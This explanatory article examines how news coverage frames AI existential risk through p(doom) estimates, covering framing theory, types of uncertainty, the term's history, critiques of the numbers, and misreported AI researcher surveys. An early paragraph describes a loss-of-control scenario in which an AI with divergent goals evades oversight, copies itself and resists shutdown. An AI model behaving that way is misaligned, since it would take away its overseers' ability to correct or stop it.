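# Scientific uncertainty and p(doom) estimates in news coverage of AI risk

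## The uncertainty frame and the origin of p(doom)

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. AI researchers shared these estimates with each other for years. Since 2023, journalists have reported them too, along with survey percentages, disagreements between experts and changing forecast dates. This coverage presents catastrophic AI risk as an unsettled scientific question. Researchers who study the news call this a scientific-uncertainty frame, and they knew it from climate reporting long before anyone applied it to AI.

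The risk takes two broad forms, which the American news site Axios described for general readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People could misuse very capable AI, for instance to make biological or chemical weapons or to attack infrastructure. They could also lose control of it. A system with goals unlike its makers' might evade oversight, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. One feared route to loss of control is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build stronger versions of itself before humans can understand them.

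### Frames

The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), who wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, and so to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact salient by placing it high in the story, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which a story could use without making any false statements. In this frame, civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral charge against them, and US support for the other side was the remedy.

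Entman illustrated the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice in terms of deaths (400 die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies), the share choosing certainty fell to 22%. A p(doom) of 10% can likewise be described as a 90% chance that AI causes no such catastrophe, and a headline usually has room for only one of these descriptions.

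Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own ideas to it. He added that a reporter can follow every rule of objectivity and still pass on a dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not make a second interpretation as easy for an inattentive reader to notice as the first.

The frames for science news that Nisbet and Scheufele list in *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues* include social progress, economic competitiveness, morality, public accountability and a middle way between extremes. Their "scientific/technical uncertainty" frame makes a story about expert understanding, including "what is known and unknown" and "invoking or undermining consensus". A story that reports firm agreement among scientists belongs to this frame as much as a story that casts doubt on it, since both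 make the issue a matter of what experts know. They also argued in *What's Next for Science Communication?* (2009) against the assumption that poor science literacy causes public conflicts over science and that better literacy would end them. If they are right, the choice of frame matters even when readers have the facts.

The typology lists the uncertainty frame next to one that Nisbet and Scheufele call Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster or runaway science. This second frame covers both calls for precaution against catastrophe and the fatalistic idea that the path is chosen and there is no turning back. The "p" in p(doom) belongs to the uncertainty frame and the "doom" to Pandora's box, and this combination may be part of why the term spreads so easily.

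A single article can shift the same number from one frame to another within a few lines. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The article then compares this to a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety announces, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison turns the 10% from a description of the limits of what experts know into a scandal about who permits such a risk, which makes the story one of public accountability.

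### Kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertain" can mean several things in a news story, and researchers have not settled on one way to measure it: *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026), a review of 58 studies, found 68 different measures. A simple typology is enough here. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sort what a text can convey into four kinds:

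- Consensus uncertainty: experts disagree, or the evidence conflicts. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".
- Technical uncertainty: a claim comes as a probability, a range or a value with error bars. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome.
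- Deficient uncertainty: there is a known gap in knowledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios that models are developing faster than humans can anticipate and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".
- Scientific uncertainty: every finding is provisional, however good. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and a later edition may judge otherwise.

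Gustafson and Rice use "scientific uncertainty" to mean only the permanent possibility of revision, while the scientific-uncertainty frame covers all four kinds of uncertainty. Unlike the age of a rock, what AI systems can do changes as companies build new ones, so a finding about it may need revision even if the original work contained no error.

Gustafson and Rice sorted uncertainty into types because experiments on whether it damages the credibility of science had given contradictory results. Separating disagreement among experts from numerical ranges resolved some of the contradictions.

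P(doom) is hard to place in this scheme because it conveys deficient uncertainty in a technical form. It is given as a percentage, often as a range, but the ranges that Gustafson and Rice have in mind reflect measurement error, approximations in models and statistical assumptions. A p(doom) usually has no measurement or explicit model behind it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess". *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, an article in The Spectator, called p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way for people to express the strength of a belief. Both remarks are reasons to doubt the precision of the figures, but much weaker reasons to dismiss the worry, because a person can have no idea whether a risk is nearer 5% or 25% and still have good grounds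 for thinking it is not negligible.

A news story can change the kind of uncertainty again by presenting estimates together. Axios placed estimates from Yampolskiy, LeCun, Elon Musk, Amodei and Hinton close together. Each estimate expressed one person's doubt about the future, but together they show experts disagreeing, which is consensus uncertainty, even though the five may have been answering different questions.

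### From a forum comment to the news

The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. He was commenting on an essay about whether our Earth is one of the failures among all the ways history could have gone. Its author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known predictors of AI catastrophe. Tyler himself was sceptical of doom. On the forum in 2010, he compared Yudkowsky's institute to other "DOOM-mongering" organisations and suggested that people who set out to save the world might exaggerate the danger to win attention and funds. He argued that talk of the end of the world has social explanations "more-or-less independent of the actual value of p(DOOM)". Critics of p(doom) still raise much the same suspicion.

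There are few records of the term from the next decade. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion in late 2021, but nobody seems to have established whether he got it from Tyler, heard it in conversation or came up with it independently. By then or soon afterwards, it was jargon in the forum's circle and among AI researchers.

The term p(doom) came to wider notice in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Hinton, began to warn publicly of the dangers. In mid-July the Australian broadcaster ABC ran a feature on the term, which it said had started as a "dark in-joke". The feature reported an estimate of about 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also gave some of his reasoning, which started from a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade and a better than even chance that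 AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Later reports have often repeated the 20% without this reasoning.

The next burst of coverage came over two days in December. On 6 December Kevin Roose of the New York Times published "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* (2023) followed a day later, listing Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent and Yudkowsky's as above 95 percent. It warned that nobody knows the actual probability and that the answer depends on what one means by doom. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), published the same day and prompted by Roose's story, introduced the term as new slang, alongside "rizz", the Oxford word of the year.

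Fast Company and Business Insider both called p(doom) a score, a word that describes the person who holds it rather than the likelihood of an event. Business Insider told its readers that a high score makes you a "doomer". Others have since proposed reading the number mainly as a social signal that the speaker belongs to the group of people who have thought seriously about AI risk. Journalists have also given their own estimates, including Roose, who put his at 5% to 15%, and Business Insider's writer, who offered "maybe 0.05". That is one chance in 2,000 on the article's own scale of 0 to 100, but one in twenty on the scale of 0 to 1 that The Spectator uses. The article does not make clear which the writer meant, though it hardly mattered at the time because the piece was a joke.

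By 2024 the term was familiar enough for a LessWrong writer, Isaac King, to ask people to stop using it, and for the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard to name a record label after it. People well outside AI research had also given estimates, including Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who put hers at about 15%. In September 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which does not necessarily mean extinction. P(doom) reached general news a year later, when a departing Anthropic researcher's warning spread across social media and Axios described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers calculate such odds.

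Entman, borrowing from the sociologist William Gamson, remarks that a frame gains great power once a single term encodes it, because anyone who then uses other words risks sounding less credible or not being understood. The history of p(doom) fits this pattern. A researcher who thinks p(doom) is a bad question now has to answer it anyway or spend the interview explaining why they won't.

### What "experts disagree" can mean

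The statement "Experts disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity" is true, but readers can interpret it in two quite different ways. They may conclude that informed people have studied the question closely and reached widely different estimates, some of them alarming. That is useful information about the state of knowledge, and a sensible person might act on it. Or they may conclude that nobody knows anything, so any view is acceptable, including the view that there is nothing to worry about. To decide between these interpretations, readers need to know how expert opinion is distributed, what experts disagree about, and what, if anything, they agree on.

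False balance is the practice of giving two sides equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Climate coverage is the classic case. False balance need not come from bad faith, since an editor can produce it by insisting on hearing the other side. Gustafson and Rice's list of the forces that put uncertainty into science news includes well-meant journalistic norms, poor training in science, the real limits of knowledge, and deliberate disinformation of the kind that presented the science of tobacco and of climate change as unsettled.

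The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists tell the audience where most evidence and expert opinion lie while still reporting dissent. This takes more work than quoting sources, because the journalist has to find out where the weight lies. That is hard for AI catastrophe. There are no past cases to count, so expert judgement has to stand in for much of the evidence, and it is not obvious who the relevant experts are. If expert opinion really is split, giving both sides equal space is accurate and isn't false balance.

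A story can also mislead by presenting only the two extremes. Pairing Yampolskiy's 99.99% with LeCun's dismissal would give readers the impression that the field is divided between certainty and scorn. It would leave out the figures from Musk, Amodei and Hinton that Axios printed in the same article, which all fall between 10% and 25%. Those three are hardly a representative sample of the field, though, since they are people reporters like to quote.

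Gustafson and Rice note that journalists sometimes make the opposite error, presenting preliminary or complex findings as more certain than they are, either to keep a story simple or because they fear caveats will make it less credible. Reporting a guess of 10% as a calculated risk is an error of this kind. People worried about AI can therefore complain that coverage treats a scientist's warning and a casual dismissal as equally well supported, while sceptics can complain that it presents gut feelings as measurements. The stories above show that each complaint is sometimes fair.

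## What a stated probability of extinction can mean

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The older, frequentist view bases probability on how often something happens. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2024), gives the example of an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing a hundred balls and counting the white ones.

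An accident rate works in much the same way. An insurer counts past crashes among similar drivers and assumes that next year will resemble the past. A weather forecast is closer to a p(doom), because "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" describes a single event. But forecasters derive that figure from physics and long records, as the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) points out in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. They also issue so many forecasts that anyone can check their calibration, meaning whether it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance. Nobody can check a p(doom) this way, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

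Subjective probabilities can still be reliable. Alexander points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who put numbers on one-off events such as an impeachment. Alexander says that events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. The problems with p(doom) go beyond subjectivity, because people who give one are often answering different questions, and it is unclear whether anyone has comparable skill at forecasting AI risk.

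### Outcome, period, conditions and deference

Before comparing two figures, a reader needs to know what outcome and period each one covers, what conditions it assumes, and whether the speaker has adjusted it towards other people's views.

The choice of which outcome counts as doom can more than double a p(doom) estimate. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He gave 46% to the broader possibility that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same period. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and a reporter could print either as Christiano's p(doom). One LessWrong writer describes people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humans but still put their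 p(doom) near zero, because humanity would not be extinct if a few thousand people survived.

The time period attached to an estimate is easily lost. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote of a risk above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes these words but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which is less than half as long. Her table of five well-known estimates gives no time periods.

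Christiano's figures are also conditional, since they cover only the period after someone builds powerful AI. A person who doubts that anyone will do so this century could accept his 20% and still have a tiny p(doom). Bengio's estimate of about 20% shows how much a condition can change the figure. Two of his inputs were a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance of a large-scale attack on humanity after that. These multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the possibility that such an attack fails. If his entire 20% depends on human-level AI arriving within the decade, his probability of catastrophe given that arrival is 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40%, and he could have given reporters that figure without changing any of his beliefs.

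A p(doom) estimate also depends on how people are expected to respond to the danger. Some people give a low number because they think superintelligence would be so dangerous that humanity will notice and slow down. A newspaper reader would probably find that number reassuring, even though the people giving it are alarmed. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* points out that people can likewise give a high number either because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe or because they think it can but won't. If most people hold the second view and everyone assumes they hold the first, the numbers could encourage a fatalism that helps bring the catastrophe about.

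Hinton is the best example of deference. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said he personally thought the risk was above 50%. He preferred to give 10% to 20% to take account of the opinions of everyone he knew, because other people thought the risk was lower. The higher figure is his independent impression and the lower is his overall judgement, so both are accurate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* prints the higher figure, and news reports usually print the lower.

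Deferring is sensible for someone who wants a single best guess, but it distorts the result when others then average the guesses. The same LessWrong writer imagines people guessing the number of beans in a jar. One writes down 1,000. An expert who was about to write 5,000 sees this and writes 3,000 instead. The average is now 2,000 rather than 3,000, because the first guess has counted twice. A news story double-counts in the same way when it lists Hinton's 10% to 20% beside his colleagues' estimates as if each were a separate opinion.

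### From a decade to a century

Figures for different periods can be converted if the risk is the same in every decade, an assumption known as a constant hazard. If the chance of catastrophe in one decade is *p*, the chance of avoiding it for *n* decades is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the risk over the whole period is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 10% risk per decade therefore becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a century, while a 5% risk per century is 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%, per decade. An estimate of 10% for a decade thus implies about twenty times as much risk in that decade as an estimate of 5% for the century, although the number in a headline is only twice as large.

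| Stated figure | Risk per decade | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in a decade | 10% | 65% |
| 20% in thirty years | 7% | 52% |
| 10% in thirty years | 3.5% | 30% |
| 20% in a century | 2.2% | 20% |
| 5% in a century | 0.5% | 5% |

The thirty-year rows correspond to Hinton's range as newspapers reported it in December 2024. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% still seemed reasonable and that 1% would be silly. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he also said that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. If these figures are taken literally, the same 10% now covers a third of the time, so the yearly risk has tripled although the headline figure has barely changed.

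Assuming a constant hazard is convenient, but there are good reasons to think the assumption is false here. In *AI Reference Classes*, which looks for historical comparisons for AI risk, Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) separates risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from risks that attach to a single event, such as the invention of a technology. If most of the danger lies in the few years when AI first overtakes people, someone who expects those years to fall in the next decade might give 10% for that decade and only slightly more for the century, while someone who expects them in the 2050s might give almost nothing for the next decade and 10% for the century.

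The conversion also fails when the level of risk is uncertain. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 20% per decade or zero. The risk for the first decade is 10%, as before, but the risk over a century is about 45%, not 65%, because each decade that humanity survives makes zero risk more likely. The conversions in the table can help readers spot figures that aren't comparable, but they can't show what a speaker would have said about another period.

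### The argument that nothing supports the numbers

An estimate may have no basis even when all its conditions are spelled out. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most thorough case for this. They wrote that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a trustworthy model, or the personal judgement of someone with a good track record.

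Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one in question. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. The pseudonymous blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths from today's AI are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

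A good model can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact that would end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either. A reader commenting on the essay added that there is no obvious way to define AI risk without any human effort to reduce it, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. The equivalent risk from asteroids is well defined because their paths do not depend on us, and climate scientists can describe a future without mitigation.

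The remaining basis for a stated probability of extinction is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". These judgements vary by orders of magnitude, even among people who spent months in a forecasting tournament trying to persuade one another. A good record of forecasting elections wouldn't settle who is right, just as it wouldn't make a forecaster credible about aliens landing next year.

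They also argue that no realistic record could expose someone who exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. If G's floor is ε, F's average advantage per question is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Chance variation in the scores hides differences this small unless the number of resolved questions reaches the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ respectively, which is a hundred million or a trillion for a floor of 1%. Meanwhile, the logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for understating a risk, and a forecaster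 who gives zero probability to something that then happens can never recover. Anyone unsure of the right figure therefore has a reason to report the high end of their range.

The scoring argument is hard to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they suggest that the published estimates are probably too high. They reason that people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which is plausible. But they say almost nothing about why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the ground that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. Who must justify a policy has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low.

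### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can put a probability on a unique event, and they say they largely agree with Alexander about this. They object that these particular estimates are bad and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of them. A common response, that they had misunderstood probability, is therefore mistaken. For example, the podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024) accused them of a simple error about Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people update on evidence.

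Alexander's defence of stating probabilities is strongest on language. An expert might think humans are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, but "unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance, and space agencies might act differently on each. Refusing to give a number leaves the vagueness in place and hides the speaker's opinion. He also compares "Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" to "climatologists believe global warming is real". Both statements direct readers to experts whose arguments they can read, though neither is itself an argument. The comparison is fair to Bengio, but climatologists largely agree with one another and AI researchers don't, so a reader who consults AI researchers will find conflicting conclusions. Samotsvety's successes in forecasting impeachments also don't show that anybody is calibrated about extinction.

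Alexander also argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased without knowing which way. He says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd are drawing on things they do know, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed it. The podcast episode *contra scott alexander on probability* attacks this use of 50%. A standard problem is that the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. By the same logic, someone who knows nothing and sees three outcomes (AI destroys the world, transforms it or fizzles out) would put the chance of destruction at a third.

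If a probability doesn't show how much the person who gave it knows, a reporter can ask. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a way to record the answer. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls one in six the belief, four in six the plausibility, and the gap between them ignorance.

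Lohn would have experts on AI divide 100% between certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does one who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, because the ratio of evidence for catastrophe to evidence against it is one to three in both cases. But the second expert is telling a government something very different from the first: that catastrophe is almost entirely plausible and there is hardly any evidence either way. Lohn's scheme doesn't make anyone's judgement more accurate, but it does prevent readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement.

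Another reply is that decisions imply a number whether or not anybody states one. If a safety measure costs *C* and would prevent a catastrophe with a loss of *L*, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation favors adopting it when the probability of the catastrophe is above *C*/*L*. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, a government that rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%. This shows that declining to estimate isn't neutral, but it gives only a threshold and doesn't help anyone choose between 5% and 25% if both are above it. It also requires a value for *L*, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even the tiniest probability will justify anything. The essay *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* rejects the method and recommends choosing whichever option best survives criticism. People often do decide that way, although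 an observer could still work out which probabilities would make their choice foolish.

The same reasoning can be used against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that help even if the risk is negligible and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Their essay does not address a reader's objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also work if the risk is high.

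### What the number is for

When p(doom) reached the general public in September 2026, the argument moved from whether the figures were sound to why people gave them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions of doom "hurtful", as Herb Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*. Huang also complained that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research and did not become scientific because a scientist had said it. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, relayed to Chinese readers by 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he wasn't predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of flipping over. Hinton thereby conceded Huang's point about the science but kept the warning. However, the comparison makes his figure look better grounded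 than it is, because a car's risk of flipping over can be tested.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) writes that people make forecasts as small talk, to attract attention, to build a reputation and sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with decisions. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form the computers would take. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would not have foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a regulator can't learn from a p(doom) of 10% whether to worry about engineered viruses or about systems that escape control.

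Shendruk is harsher and calls the number "a hunch with a percent sign". When a famous expert gives one, she writes, reputation stands in for the missing data, and averaging many such numbers produces another baseless number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science assume it rests on something like the earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology that epidemiologists could draw on in the Covid pandemic. Gold agrees that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without attaching a probability. He is probably right about the impression a bare percentage gives. But a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that words can be ambiguous, since an AI safety researcher and a climate scientist will both call the risk in their field "high", though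 they may mean very different things.

That comment came in a long dispute on LessWrong in 2026 that began with a post by the inventor of the bean-jar example. The inventor is deeply worried about AI and doesn't object to probabilities in general, but hates p(doom) because it sounds exact while being vague and makes the future seem like a sports match that we can only watch. A husband who tells his wife that there is an 8% chance of divorce within five years, for example, may raise the chance by saying so. The post recommends asking people what has changed their minds. A born pessimist who has moved from odds of 99 to 1 on doom to odds of 9 to 1 still sounds hopeless, but has seen evidence strong enough to cut the odds elevenfold, and a listener needs to hear about that evidence.

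Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his podcast Doom Debates for a p(doom), defended the practice while agreeing that haggling over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. More than a third of his guests give a number below 10% or above 90%, and he finds that their policy views often follow from this. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball less than 0.1%, which made their disagreement about regulation much easier to understand. On this account, the number is a rough way of sorting people before the real conversation starts. That works on a two-hour podcast, but much less well in a news story that prints the figure without discussing it.

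Like many newspaper readers, the mathematician Timothy Gowers knew that clever people were frightened of AI but didn't know how worried he ought to be, which is why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Instead of collecting estimates, he read the arguments. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes them as layers: the objections that occur to everyone, the standard answers to them, the answers to those answers, and so on. He found that most of his own objections had belonged to the first layer, including the objection that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

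Gowers does use a probability to explain why the work might be worth doing. If mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. This calculation depends only on the change in risk. A fall from 50% to 49.9% saves as many lives in expectation as a fall from 5% to 4.9%, so someone could accept the argument without settling on a p(doom). They would still have to estimate how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, and nobody has a reference class for that either.

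## Surveys of AI researchers and the percentages taken from them

Journalists who distrust one famous person's p(doom) estimate can quote a survey instead. Surveys avoid some of the problems with personal estimates because everyone answers a written question and no one is included just for being quotable. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

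### Who answered which question

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views or fame. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a larger round in October 2023, which covered six conferences and journals. AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses in that round and received replies from 2,778 people, or 15%.

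All respondents got one general question about risk. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist some day, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because "extremely bad" could cover many outcomes, Grace added two questions in 2022, and a third in 2023, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of these added questions at random.

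| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome (general question) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing either | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing either within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

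Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Respondents may think nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they may not have paid much attention to the time limit.

### How 81 people became half of AI researchers

The most famous claim from these surveys came from the 2022 question about the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI. Of the 162 people who answered, 81, or half, gave 10% or more, and the median was 10%. The broader question, about a catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, had 149 answers and a median of 5%. The two medians are inconsistent, because a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than the whole category.

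When Grace announced the results in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she remarked that it was odd for the loss-of-control question to draw higher answers than the more general one. The two small random groups that answered these questions may have differed by chance, or respondents may have found a specific story easier to believe than a general one, an error that psychologists attribute to the representativeness heuristic. The second explanation now seems more likely, because the loss-of-control question drew higher answers again in 2023, from four times as many people.

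In spring 2023 the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used the higher figure in a widely shared talk, *The AI Dilemma*. Harris's website said that "half of AI researchers" believed there was at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. Tegmark shortened this in Time, writing that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In a New York Times essay, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed the estimate to over 700 academics. Harris also posted a picture of a crashed aeroplane, claiming that 50% thought there was a 10% chance "EVERYONE DIES".

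By this stage the 10% was being attributed to 700 people instead of 162, and to extinction alone instead of extinction or disempowerment. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, so he applied the 10% to something very close to the broader question, for which the median was 5%.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim, pointed out that only 81 people had given a probability of 10% or higher, and was not convinced by the survey. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, repeated the count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She called the claim false and objected to treating 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Mathias Sundin calculated a response rate of 4%, based on 162 answers to 4,271 invitations.

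Mitchell's count is correct, and it corrects the claim that 700 people answered the question. But it is less damaging than it sounds. With 162 people picked at random from the respondents, chance would typically move a result of 50% by no more than about eight percentage points either way, and the size of the whole field hardly affects that margin. The 4% is also misleading. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most respondents never saw the question because the survey software had randomly given them a different one.

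Other results also support the figure of "half". In 2022, 48% of the 559 people who answered the general question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and in 2023, 51% of 661 people gave at least 10% on the loss-of-control question. An accurate summary would have been that about half the researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of AI and, as a result, die out or permanently lose its power. The popular version left out permanent loss of power, used the question with the highest answers, and extended the result to the 83% of researchers who had not replied.

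### One survey, many headlines

The 655 answers to the hundred-year question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, and 41% of them were 10% or more. To see how all three figures can be true, suppose ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. The middle two answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 143, so the mean is 14.3%. Four of the ten answers, or 40%, are at least 10%.

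If the most worried of the ten raised their estimate from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 17.3% and the median would stay at 5%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is the probability you would use if you had to pick one respondent at random and trust that person completely. It suits someone who wants to give every answer some weight, including the alarming ones. The field has not agreed on an estimate, so neither figure represents a consensus.

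Opinion can also change while the median stays the same. The median answer to the general question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%. The share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. By these measures, researchers became slightly less worried in 2023, the year p(doom) reached the newspapers.

On the general question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group also gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views, and a reporter could cite them in either a hopeful story or a frightening one. A separate question asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of the 671 who answered, 55% chose "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

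| 2023 result | A headline it would support |
|---|---|
| Median of 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk of human extinction or lasting disempowerment within a century |
| Mean of 14.4% | AI researchers put the risk at 14% on average |
| 41% gave 10% or more | Four in ten AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk |
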